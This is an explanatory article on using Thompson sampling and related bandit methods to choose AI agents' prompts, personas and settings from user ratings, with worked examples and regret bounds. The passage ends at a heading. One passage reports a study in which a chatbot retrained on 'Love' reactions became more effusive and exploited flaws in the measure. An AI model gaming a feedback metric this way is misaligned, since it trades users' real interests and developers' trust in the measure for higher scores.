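# Thompson sampling for steering AI agents with user feedback

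## Choosing an agent's behaviour from user feedback

Thompson sampling is a rule for repeatedly choosing among options whose value is uncertain and can be learned only by trying them. William R. Thompson of Yale University described it in 1933 for trials comparing medical treatments. Internet companies began using it about eighty years later to choose advertisements and page designs. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, systems that combine a language model with tools, a memory and a way of talking to users.

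A company might have an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its staff have written several system prompts, the standing instructions that the language model receives before the customer's message, including one for short, direct answers and one for worked steps and a closing question. The company doesn't know which prompt customers will prefer. Each conversation uses one prompt, and the customer can press thumbs up or thumbs down at the end. The company wants as many thumbs up as it can get, including while it is still learning which prompt customers prefer.

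Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines does not know their payout rates and learns about a machine only by playing it. Here each system prompt is an arm, and the rating is the reward, with 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down. In the simplest version, arm $k$ has a fixed success probability $\theta_k$, the long-run share of its rated conversations that end in a thumbs up. In more complex versions, the best arm depends on features of the user, or the user picks between two answers.

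The usual yardstick is regret. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, define it for a single period as the gap between the best arm's success probability and that of the chosen arm. The total over $T$ conversations, with $x_t$ for the arm in conversation $t$, is

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_k \theta_k-\theta_{x_t}\right).$$

If the best prompt pleases 80 percent of customers and the prompt shown to a customer pleases 60 percent, regret grows by 0.2, whichever button that customer presses. The company cannot calculate its regret from its logs because it does not know the true rates. Researchers can calculate regret exactly in simulations, where they set the rates themselves.

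A company choosing between prompts has to balance exploitation, which means using the prompt that looks best so far, against exploration, which means trying another one to learn about it. If it only exploits, it may settle on a mediocre prompt that happened to get good feedback early. But exploring for too long means it keeps giving customers answers that it already has good reason to think are worse.

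### From counts to a choice

Thompson sampling starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the company thinks about an arm's success probability before any ratings come in. Ratings turn the prior into a posterior, the same description after the evidence. For thumbs up and thumbs down the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

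The Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and narrows around that mean as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts every arm at Beta(1,1), a flat distribution under which every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A thumbs up adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a thumbs down adds 1 to $\beta$, so after $S$ ups and $F$ downs the posterior is Beta($1+S$, $1+F$). The learner therefore needs to store only two counts per prompt.

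For each new conversation the procedure runs as follows.

1. Look up each prompt's counts, and from them its Beta distribution.
2. Draw one random number from each distribution, as a guess at that prompt's success probability.
3. Use the prompt with the highest draw.
4. When the rating arrives, add 1 to the matching count of that prompt. The other prompts' counts stay as they were.

A greedy rule differs only in the second step, where it uses the mean of each distribution instead of a random draw. Russo and colleagues print the two algorithms side by side to show this. They also warn against a common misreading, which is to draw a simulated rating instead of a success probability. Suppose two prompts have success probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent knows both almost exactly. Simulated ratings would still favour the worse prompt a third of the time (with ties broken by a coin toss),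 and more feedback would not reduce that share.

### Two prompts and five ratings

Suppose prompt A has received three thumbs up and one thumbs down, and prompt B has received one thumbs down. With a Beta(1,1) prior for each prompt, A's posterior is Beta(4,2), with mean 2/3, and B's is Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3.

How often will B's draw beat A's? The density of Beta(1,2) is $2(1-\theta)$, so B's draw exceeds any given number $a$ with probability $(1-a)^2$. It remains to average this over A's possible draws. If $\theta_A$ follows Beta(4,2), then $1-\theta_A$ follows Beta(2,4), and

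$$P(\theta_B>\theta_A)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta_A)^2\right]=\frac{2\cdot 3}{6\cdot 7}=\frac{1}{7}.$$

So the next customer gets B with probability 1/7. If that happens, the rating changes B's chance at the following turn:

| State of the evidence | B's posterior | B's mean | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Beta(1,2) | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| B shown and liked | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | 2/7 |
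| B shown and disliked | Beta(1,3) | 1/4 | 1/14 |

Ratings of A also change B's chance of being chosen. Another thumbs up for A would lower that chance to 3/28, and a thumbs down for A would raise it to 3/14.

Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, found a way to get such probabilities without calculation, using ball bearings in a cardboard box. For the ratings above, the box holds five white balls for A and two black ones for B, in each case one more than the number of ratings. After a shake, the balls line up in random order, and B gets the next customer if both black balls come before the second white one. The two black balls can occupy the seven places in 21 ways, three of which meet this condition, so the probability is again 1/7.

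The number 1/7 is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that B is the better prompt. One draw from each posterior gives a possible state of affairs, and B is better in a seventh of such draws. Choosing the prompt that is better in the draw therefore shows B a seventh of the time. In *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, Scott (2014) gives the example of an arm with a 23 percent chance of being the best, which has a 23 percent chance of getting the next observation.

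Exploration therefore fades as evidence accumulates, without anyone setting a schedule. *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (Scott, 2010) compares an arm with 20 successes and 30 failures to a newer arm with 2 successes and 1 failure. The older arm still has about an 18 percent chance of being better. Once the newer arm has 20 successes and 10 failures, which is the same success rate, that chance drops to 0.8 percent.

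Because it explores, Thompson sampling is worse for the next customer than showing the prompt that looks better so far. In the two-prompt example, a company that always shows A picks the worse prompt with probability 1/7, about 14 percent. Thompson sampling picks the worse one with probability $2\cdot\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{7}=12/49$, about 24 percent. Any advantage has to come from later customers.

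Showing prompt B once instead of A loses 1/3 of a thumbs up on average, the difference between their means. Knowing for certain which prompt is better would gain an average of 1/42 of a thumbs up per conversation, compared with always showing A. Even if a single trial of B could settle the question, it would therefore take 14 further conversations to make up the loss, and one rating is weak evidence. Yet Thompson sampling shows B with the same probability, 1/7, whether the assistant has ten conversations ahead of it or ten million. This hardly matters for a prompt that serves a whole customer base, but it matters a good deal for an assistant that learns each user's taste separately from a handful of ratings.

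### Other ways to choose

A greedy rule would show A to the next customer and keep showing it. B's mean would stay at 1/3 because nobody sees B, and it would take seven thumbs down in a row for A's mean to fall below that. If B actually pleases 90 percent of customers and A 65 percent, the company will most likely never find out, and its regret will grow by 0.25 with every conversation.

Russo and colleagues simulated this trap with three arms whose true success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in ten thousand runs of a thousand periods each. An arm that succeeds on its first two trials has an estimated rate of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the untried arms. If that arm is the worst of the three, its estimate settles near 0.7, which is still above 1/2, so the greedy rule keeps choosing it. Some greedy runs never reached the best arm. Under Thompson sampling, the vast majority of runs were using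 the best arm by the end.

The simplest fix is epsilon-greedy, which follows the greedy rule most of the time but picks an arm at random with a small probability $\epsilon$. This keeps it from getting stuck on an inferior arm, but it wastes trials on arms that are already known to be poor. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two arms have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five trials, with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third might be better. Epsilon-greedy tries the second and third arms equally often, whereas Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would waste many more trials on a catalogue of fifty prompts, most of them plainly poor.

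Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules take a different route and pick the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, the mean plus a bonus for uncertainty. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) uses such a rule to choose an agent's memory operations. In a given state of the agent, each operation $a$ gets the score

$$Q_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}},$$

where $Q_a$ is its estimated value, $N_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it in that state, and $N$ the number of visits to the state. Apply this to the two prompts, with plain averages of 3/4 and 0 as the estimates. At $c=1$ the rule picks A, by 1.38 to 1.27. At $c=1.5$ it picks B, by 1.90 to 1.70. Somebody has to choose $c$. Thompson sampling has no such constant in its basic form, although the prior does some of the same work.

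UCB is also deterministic, which matters for a busy assistant because ratings often reach the learner in batches, hours after the conversations. As Scott observed in 2014, such a rule chooses the same arm for every user until the next update, whereas Thompson sampling spreads users over the arms in proportion to each arm's probability of being best.

Most companies already know the fixed A/B test, in which they split traffic evenly for a preset period and then adopt the winner. Scott compared it with Thompson sampling on two simulated web pages, where 0.1 percent of visits to one page and 0.11 percent of visits to the other led to a purchase or similar success. A conventional test with a 95 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about 4.5 million visits. The simulated Thompson sampling updated once a day, on 100 visits, and stopped when the potential gain from continuing had become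 small. It found the better page in 84 of 100 runs. About two thirds of the runs lost fewer than ten successes by showing the worse page, whereas a conventional test of similar reliability loses hundreds.

The saving was found in simulations where visitors behaved exactly as the statistical model assumed, which real visitors may not do. At 100 visits a day, the conventional test would take about 125 years, and only 29 of the 100 bandit runs finished within a year. If an assistant receives 100 ratings a day, neither method is likely to separate two prompts that differ this slightly.

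Fixed tests still have the advantage of measuring every arm well, including the losing ones, whereas a bandit is designed to gather only enough evidence on a poor arm to drop it. A team that needs to know how much worse a prompt is, and in what respect, is better off with a fixed test that uses equal groups.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight successive A/B tests, each about 48 hours long, used to improve the system prompt of Ash, a live mental-health chatbot. Each test compared one to three new prompts with the current one. The team promoted the candidate that most increased the share of users who came back the next day, provided it passed safety checks. Only two of the eight tests crossed the team's 95 percent threshold. The measured gains compounded to 29.4 percent, but a winner picked from noisy results tends to look better than it is, and correcting for this lowered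 the estimate to 13.2 percent.

### From two treatments to web pages

Thompson's 1933 paper in *Biometrika* proposed giving each of two rival treatments to a share of patients equal to the probability that it is the better one. He chose those shares because they make the risk of wrongly giving the first treatment equal to the risk of wrongly giving the second. In 1935 he extended the scheme to more than two treatments and tested it with his box. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, four runs of 40 imaginary patients gave the treatment that always failed to 5, 9, 7 and 5 of them, where an even split would have given it to 20. Few people noticed the work, and Herbert Robbins, whose 1952 formulation many authors treat as the start of the field, was apparently unaware of it, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019). Others reinvented the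 rule several times in the following decades. Interest revived around 2011, after Scott showed in 2010 that modern computing made the method easy to apply to almost any model of rewards, and Chapelle and Li published tests in which it did better than UCB. In 2017 Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

### What can serve as an arm

The arms can be prompts or the options for any other setting that a developer can change from one conversation or task to the next, as long as some feedback follows. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred papers and found bandit methods used to choose prompts and worked examples, external tools, the amount of text to retrieve from a database, and which of several language models should answer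 a request.

An arm can be a persona. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses six system prompts to give a tutor different personas, including a rigorous prover, a Socratic guide and a writer of concise cheat-sheets. The best persona can vary between students and, for the same student, between a definition and a calculation.

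Other arms govern work that the user never sees. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose how an agent retrieves memories of past tasks. The agent begins with five retrieval policies, which range from using no memories to recalling a great many, each with a Beta(1,1) prior. Each task ends in a score $s$ between −1 and 1 instead of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so *AEL* converts the score to $r=(s+1)/2$, then adds $r$ to $\alpha$ and $1-r$ to $\beta$. A score of 0 therefore counts as half a success and half a failure. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) also places a small chooser above an agent. The chooser uses either Thompson sampling or a UCB rule, and gives feedback less weight as it ages.

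An arm can also be a combination of settings. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, defines each arm by how the agent uses memory, gathers missing information and responds. Three memory modes, four ways of gathering information and five response styles would make 60 arms. If each arm had its own pair of counts, one user would provide very few ratings per arm. The method therefore shares evidence between combinations. If a user dislikes being asked needless questions, the estimate falls for every combination that asks them.

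Experiments with agents raise a further problem because they may involve actions, not just sentences. Jin and colleagues remove forbidden combinations before any random draw. If a user has denied access to stored memories, or a booking needs confirmation, the learner cannot try options that violate that restriction.

In all these systems, the language model stays unchanged. A small program outside the model, called a controller, learns from feedback by keeping the counts and setting the prompt, tools or style. Retraining changes the model's internal parameters. Jin and colleagues note that retraining a model for each user is costly, and impossible when the model belongs to another company that does not give access to it. A controller needs only a few numbers per user, which its developers can inspect and reset. They can also remove a bad arm quickly.

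The difference also affects how far feedback can change an assistant's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes retraining a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from its users. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate version raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7 percent and an aggressive one by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, and the aggressive version had also begun to exploit flaws in the measure. A controller that learned from the same reactions would also drift towards whichever of its prompts produced the most effusive answers, but it could only choose among prompts that people had written for it.

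Thompson sampling cannot discover a better prompt that nobody has written. To relax this limit, Xu and colleagues have a language model review recent failures and write a new retrieval policy when the average reward across all policies falls below 0.4. The new policy becomes an extra arm with a flat prior.

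## Learning from context and from pairwise choices

Linear Thompson sampling describes each option with a list of numbers, called features, and learns how much each feature is worth to the user. It can therefore use evidence about one prompt to evaluate another and take account of what the customer has asked for, neither of which is possible with separate counts for each prompt.

### Ratings that inform several behaviours

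*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave the first theoretical guarantees for this version of the algorithm. In each round, every arm $i$ has a feature vector $b_i$ with $d$ entries, which may describe the behaviour, the request or a combination of the two. The expected rating is $b_i^\top\mu$, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The learner doesn't know the weights $\mu$, but they are the same for every arm, so a rating of one arm is also evidence about any arm that shares its features.

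The simplest prior is $N(0,I)$, under which each weight independently has mean 0 and variance 1. If ratings have normally distributed noise with variance 1, the posterior is again normal, $N(\hat\mu,B^{-1})$, with

$$B=I+\sum_s b_s b_s^\top,\qquad \hat\mu=B^{-1}\sum_s r_s b_s,$$

where $b_s$ holds the features of the arm shown in round $s$ and $r_s$ is its rating. $B$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. It grows with every rating, so uncertainty shrinks for the features that the learner has tried. Each round has four steps.

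1. Work out the features of every available arm for the current request.
2. Draw one weight vector $\tilde\mu$ from $N(\hat\mu,B^{-1})$.
3. Use the arm with the highest $b_i^\top\tilde\mu$.
4. When the rating $r$ arrives, add $bb^\top$ to $B$ and $rb$ to the running sum.

Suppose an agent can be concise, and can check its understanding with the user before acting. With one feature for each habit, there are four possible behaviours. The agent does both, and the user gives it +1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The update is

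$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\mu=\begin{pmatrix}1/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Behaviour | Predicted rating, before and after | Variance, before and after | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and checks first | 0, then 2/3 | 2, then 2/3 | 37% |
| Concise only | 0, then 1/3 | 1, then 2/3 | 29% |
| Checks first only | 0, then 1/3 | 1, then 2/3 | 29% |
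| Neither | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 5% |

Before the rating, each behaviour had a 25 percent chance of being chosen. The user has never seen the agent be concise without checking, but the learner now predicts a rating of 1/3 for that behaviour, with less uncertainty than before. The model always predicts a rating of exactly 0 for the last behaviour because all its features are 0. Adding a constant feature, equal to 1 for every behaviour, would let the learner estimate that rating too.

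The −1/3 in $B^{-1}$ is negative because the learner cannot yet tell which habit led to the rating, and the more one contributed, the less the other did. Suppose the agent is next concise without checking, and the user gives it −1. The estimated weights become −1/5 for concise and 3/5 for checking first. The estimate for checking nearly doubles, even though the agent did not check this time, because checking is now the better explanation for the earlier +1.

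The reduction is larger when there are more settings. The 60 combinations of agent settings need only 12 weights if each option contributes separately. But an additive model cannot represent a user who likes short answers and likes checking but dislikes the two together. Representing that preference takes an extra feature for the pair. Jin and colleagues add pair features but leave out higher-order ones, which would nearly give every combination its own value again.

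Features can also depend on the request. In the tutoring system of Puech and colleagues, each persona has seven features for a given question. Six identify the persona, and the seventh is a separate rating model's score for how well that persona's teaching style suits the question. The system computes this score before it writes any answer, for about three cents per thousand questions. The best persona can therefore change with the question while a student's weights stay fixed.

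Agrawal and Goyal's own algorithm samples from a wider distribution than the exact posterior. It multiplies the standard deviation by $v=R\sqrt{9d\ln(t/\delta)}$, where $R$ bounds the noise, $t$ is the round and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. With $R=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, $v$ is about 7.3 in the second round of the example. The agent would then choose the combination that had just earned the top rating only 19 percent of the time, less often than before the rating. The extra spread is there to make the proof work, and it would greatly hurt a controller that gets few ratings per user.

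### From choices to utilities

Many products show two answers and ask which is better. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, describe such comparisons as more natural and reliable than absolute scores. To learn from them, the learner needs a rule that links what an answer is worth to how often users pick it. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer $x$ has a utility $u(x)$ and

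$$P(x\text{ preferred to }x')=\sigma\big(u(x)-u(x')\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(x'))}}.$$

If two answers have equal utility, the user has a 50 percent chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the answer with higher utility is 73 percent when the gap is 1, 88 percent when it is 2 and 95 percent when it is 3. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every utility would change nothing the learner could observe, and two poor answers can produce the same pattern of choices as two excellent ones.

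Puech and colleagues multiply the gap by a constant $\beta$ that sets how noisy users' choices are. With $\beta=4$, a gap of 0.25 already gives the 73 percent preference. They also make utility a weighted sum of features, so every choice is evidence about the difference between two feature vectors. If a user chooses between two concise answers, only one of which checks first, the conciseness features cancel and the choice is evidence about checking alone.

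Pairwise choices make the posterior harder to work with. With a Beta prior, the learner updates on a thumbs up or down by adding 1 to one of the distribution's parameters. With a Bradley-Terry model, it has to multiply a normal prior by a logistic curve for each choice. The product belongs to no standard family, so there is no short formula for updating it and no ready-made way to sample from it. The same problem arises when the learner uses a logistic model for thumbs up and thumbs down.

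The Laplace approximation replaces the awkward posterior with a normal distribution that matches it at its peak. Russo and colleagues derive it from a second-order expansion of the log density $\ln g$ around its highest point $\bar\theta$. The slope there is zero, so the leading term is the curvature, and

$$g(\theta)\approx N\big(\bar\theta,\,C^{-1}\big),\qquad C=-\nabla^2\ln g(\bar\theta).$$

Suppose a single weight $\theta$ for conciseness has prior $N(0,1)$, and a user picks a concise answer over one that differs only in being longer. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\theta^2/2}\sigma(\theta)$, which peaks where $\theta=1-\sigma(\theta)$, at about 0.401. The curvature of the negative log posterior there is $1+\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))\approx1.24$, so the Laplace approximation is a normal distribution with mean 0.40 and variance 0.81. Numerical integration of the exact posterior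 gives a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, so the approximation is very close for one weight and one choice.

Thompson sampling with the Laplace approximation also works on a larger problem. Russo and colleagues simulated a service that recommends one of 184,756 driving routes, built from shared road segments, and receives a single yes-or-no rating for the whole route. The method's regret per period fell towards zero. An agent that gets one rating for a whole combination of settings faces a similar problem.

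Implementations approximate the posterior differently, which matters when data are scarce. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes Chapelle and Li's version for display advertising, which keeps only a separate variance for each weight. For the agent above, this would discard the −1/3 that let a bad rating for conciseness raise the estimate for checking. *Mixed-Effect Thompson Sampling* (2022) approximates the likelihood, the part that comes from the data, and then combines it with the prior. This cannot work after a single choice, because $\sigma(\theta)$ keeps rising with $\theta$ and has no peak to expand around. Puech and colleagues approximate the full posterior, including the prior, which works from the first choice.

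Thompson sampling explores through its random draws, so approximating them poorly can hurt performance. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) cites earlier work in which careless approximate sampling caused a drastic drop in performance. It uses Langevin sampling instead, which takes many small random steps that tend to move uphill on the log density. With suitable step sizes and running times, this method keeps the regret guarantee of exact Thompson sampling for the class of problems the paper analyses.

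### Choosing which two answers to show

If a learner shows two answers and regret counts both, regret is zero only when the best prompt produces both, so a good algorithm should eventually use that prompt for both. But comparing a prompt with itself gives no information about the prompts, because the probability that it wins is one half by definition. A learner that settles too early on pairing the best-looking prompt with itself gets no further evidence and cannot find out that another prompt is better.

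Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, handle this without utilities. For each pair of arms, their algorithm stores $B_{ij}$, the number of times that users preferred arm $i$ to arm $j$. The posterior for $p_{ij}$, the probability that a user prefers $i$ to $j$, is Beta($B_{ij}+1$, $B_{ji}+1$), as it was for thumbs up and down. One arm beats another if users prefer it more than half the time, and the algorithm looks for the arm that beats the most others. A round runs as follows.

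1. For every pair, compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on $p_{ij}$: the observed win rate minus or plus $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/(B_{ij}+B_{ji})}$, where $t$ is the round and $\alpha$ a constant.
2. Count how many opponents each arm could still plausibly beat, judging by its upper bounds. Keep only the arms with the highest count.
3. Draw a win probability for every pair from its Beta distribution. Among the arms that remain, the first choice is the one that beats the most opponents in this draw, with ties broken at random.
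4. Draw again, this time for every other arm against the first choice, and fix the first choice's probability against itself at 1/2.
5. Leave out any arm that has almost certainly beaten the first choice already, meaning that its lower bound is above 1/2. The arm with the highest remaining value is the second choice.
6. Show both, and add 1 to the winner's count for that pair.

Step 4 needs a fresh draw. Suppose prompt A beats every other prompt in the first draw. If step 5 reused those numbers, every other prompt would score below 1/2 against A, so A would always be paired with itself. An independent draw gives each of the other prompts a new chance to score above 1/2, in proportion to the remaining doubt.

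After only a few comparisons, the algorithm can often pair its first choice with itself, which leaves the user nothing to choose between. Say A is the first choice, B has won two of its eight comparisons with A, and C has won one of three. B's distribution against A is Beta(3,7), and a sample from it exceeds 1/2 with probability 0.09. C's is Beta(2,3), and a sample exceeds 1/2 with probability 0.31. The algorithm therefore pairs A with itself with probability $0.91\times0.69$, or about 63 percent, after eleven comparisons involving A. A live assistant could show just one answer in such rounds.

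Wu and Liu use an extreme case to explain the confidence bounds. Arm 1 beats every other arm, but only 50.1 percent of the time. Arm 2 loses narrowly to arm 1 and beats all the rest every time. In most draws arm 2 wins more matches, so without step 2 the algorithm could keep choosing it first for a very long time. The bounds eventually remove arm 2, but with $\alpha=0.51$, the value in Wu and Liu's experiments, this would take roughly eight million comparisons between the two arms. A company also has no obvious reason to want arm 1. Wu and Liu concede in a footnote that another definition of the winner may suit this case better, and they report that the elimination in step 2 seldom happened in their experiments.

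A matrix of win probabilities can represent such preferences, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent these cycles, because it gives each answer one utility, which puts all answers in a single order. But the matrix needs separate counts for each pair. Six personas make 15 pairs, while 60 combinations of agent settings make 1,770, and few users will ever make that many choices.

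The double draw is simpler with utilities. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose pairs of answers for feedback on a language model. The model writes 100 candidate answers to a request. The learner draws a utility function from its approximate posterior and takes the candidate that scores highest under it. It then draws a second function and does the same. If both draws give the same candidate, it repeats the second draw up to 30 times, and if they still match, it picks the second answer at random. The posterior is a set of ten small neural networks, and each draw picks one at random.

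Each answer in the pair thus has some chance of being the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried picking the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. That rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Their explanation is that it can select answers that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. The double draw also has a weakness in live use. Once all ten networks rank the same candidate first, the second answer is chosen at random from the remaining 99. This is acceptable when paid raters compare the answers, but it serves customers poorly.

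Puech and colleagues also require two distinct answers, so even a system that knew a student's tastes perfectly would incur regret on every question equal to the gap between the best and second-best personas. For two of their comparison methods, they tried both taking the top two personas from a single draw and taking the second persona from a fresh draw. The choice changed regret beyond that unavoidable gap by at most 2.1 percent in either direction. So when the answers must differ anyway, the second draw seems to matter little, at least with six personas and simulated students.

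Another rule, from Ben Yahmed and colleagues, selects both answers in one step by maximising the sum of the answers' estimated utilities plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero when the two answers are identical, so the rule discourages such pairs most strongly at the start, when uncertainty is greatest. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) still use posterior sampling but select the two answers independently, which removes an awkward term from the regret analysis.

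### When a prompt produces random text

The user sees only the message that the language model writes from the chosen prompt, but so far we have treated their feedback as a judgment of the prompt itself. The same prompt can produce a warm message one day and a flat one the next. If a prompt that usually produces flat messages happens to produce a warm one and gets a thumbs up, an ordinary bandit raises its estimate of that prompt's value, even though the user may have liked the message for its warmth.

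Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, build this intermediate step into the learner. Their motivating case is a health app that sends encouraging messages to a user's phone. The app observes a context $x$, such as the user's location and recent step count, and chooses a prompt $a$. The language model returns a text, and the app then observes an outcome. Full texts are too varied to model directly, so the method summarises each one in a short list of numbers $z$, for example its scores for optimism and formality. It then learns two models in place of one:

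- a treatment model, for the texts that each prompt tends to produce, $f_1(z;a,x,\theta_1)$;
- a reward model, for how users respond to a text with given qualities, $m_2(z,x;\theta_2)$.

To choose a prompt, the learner draws $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from their posteriors and computes the expected outcome of each prompt under the draw, averaged over the texts it might produce:

$$\int m_2(z,x;\theta_2)\,f_1(z;a,x,\theta_1)\,dz.$$

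The learner chooses the prompt with the highest value. Since the integral rarely has a closed-form solution, the learner can estimate it by averaging over simulated values of $z$.

Suppose prompt A produces an optimistic message 70 percent of the time and prompt B 20 percent of the time. B happens to produce an optimistic message, and the user responds well. An ordinary bandit raises its estimate for B and leaves its estimate for A unchanged. If the response raises the estimated value of optimistic messages by 0.1, the two-stage learner raises its estimate for A by 0.07 and for B by only 0.02, even though B produced the message.

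Another advantage of the treatment model is that the company can learn it without users, by running each prompt many times in advance, scoring the texts and storing the results. Brooks and colleagues call this version partially online, because only the reward model still has to learn from people. The fully online version learns both models during use.

The analysis compares upper bounds on regret, averaged over the prior, for $K$ prompts, $C$ possible contexts, $T$ rounds and $d$ text scores. Here $\sigma_1$ measures the variation from the random text, and $\sigma_2$ measures the remaining noise in users' responses. The bounds for the two-stage methods assume that the outcome is linear in the text scores, and all three bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

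| Method | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | $(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)\sqrt{CKT}$ |
| Two stages, both learned online | $\sigma_1\sqrt{CKT}+\sigma_2 d\sqrt{T}$ |
| Two stages, texts sampled in advance | $\sigma_2 d\sqrt{T}+T\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ |

The bound in the last row doesn't depend on the number of prompts. If the two sources of noise are equal and the advance sampling is accurate enough, it is better than the ordinary bound whenever $d<2\sqrt{CK}$. This condition holds for up to 28 text scores with 50 prompts and four contexts, but only up to four with five prompts and one context, where separate counts for each prompt would do almost as well.

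The term with $\varepsilon$ accounts for inaccuracy in the treatment model, where $\varepsilon$ limits the mismatch between the sampled and the true distribution of texts. The theorem requires $\varepsilon\le(\sigma_2 d/T)^2$ for this term to be negligible. With three text scores, a thousand rounds and $\sigma_2=1$, that limit is about nine millionths. Few companies could confirm such accuracy, so the bound is more useful for explaining why advance sampling helps than for guaranteeing how a given system will perform.

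Brooks and colleagues then ran simulations based on the 2023 Intern Health Study, which aimed to support the mental health of medical interns. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote the messages. The user responses were simulated, with size and noise based on the study's data, because no deployed system yet generated such messages in real time. When the outcome depended only on a message's optimism, both two-stage methods had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, and advance sampling did especially well. As the number of prompts grew, the regret of the linear version with advance sampling stayed roughly the same, as the theory predicts. The fully online version did noticeably worse in that test because it had to learn what every prompt produces in every context.

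The bounds suggest that the two-stage methods' advantage should grow as users' responses become noisier. But in the simulations, more noise made all methods perform worse and narrowed the gap between them, though the two-stage methods stayed ahead. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the signal may have become too weak for any method to learn quickly.

The main risk was the choice of text scores. In another test, users still cared only about optimism, but the learner tracked a different quality. It did well when that quality was closely correlated with optimism and worse as the correlation fell. When the correlation was weak, it could do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, which doesn't require assumptions about why users like a message. The method also assumes that the language model stays the same. If the provider updates the model, the company has to sample its prompts again, although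 what it has learned about users' tastes may still hold.

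## What is proved when users give ratings

A learner cannot find out that a prompt is worse without showing it to some customers. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved how many customers this takes in the long run. Their theorem covers every rule whose regret, whatever the true approval rates, eventually grows more slowly than any power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$. This excludes a rule that always shows prompt A, which has no regret if A is the best prompt, but whose regret grows with every conversation if another prompt is better.

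### The least that learning can cost

Let $\theta^*$ be the best prompt's success probability, $\theta_a$ that of a worse prompt, and $N_a(T)$ the number of times the rule shows the worse prompt in $T$ conversations. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, state the result for thumbs up and thumbs down. For any fraction $c$ below 1, the expected value of $N_a(T)$ eventually stays above $c$ times

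$$\frac{\ln T}{D(\theta_a,\theta^*)},\quad\text{where}\quad D(p,q)=p\,\big(\ln p-\ln q\big)+(1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p,q)$ measures how quickly ratings reveal a wrong estimate. If a prompt pleases a share $p$ of customers, each rating adds $D(p,q)$ on average to the logarithm of the odds that the share is $p$ rather than $q$. The learner therefore needs roughly $\ln T/D(p,q)$ ratings to raise those odds to about $T$ to one.

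Suppose one prompt pleases 70 percent of customers and the other 60 percent. Then $D(0.6,0.7)\approx0.0226$, and each showing of the worse prompt costs 0.1 of a thumbs up, so regret grows at least like

$$\frac{0.1}{0.0226}\ln T\approx4.4\ln T.$$

Over 10,000 conversations, this leading term is about 41 lost approvals, from showing the worse prompt about 408 times. A company that split its traffic evenly would lose 500. Over 100,000 conversations, the leading term rises only to 51, while the company with the even split would lose 5,000.

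The bound is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee that this company will lose at least 41 approvals in its first 10,000 conversations. If the two prompts had closer approval rates, 70 and 69 percent, the leading term would be about 389 lost approvals over 10,000 conversations. But always showing the worse prompt would lose only 100, and an even split would lose 50. The leading term falls below the even split's loss only after about 97,000 conversations.

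### How close Thompson sampling comes

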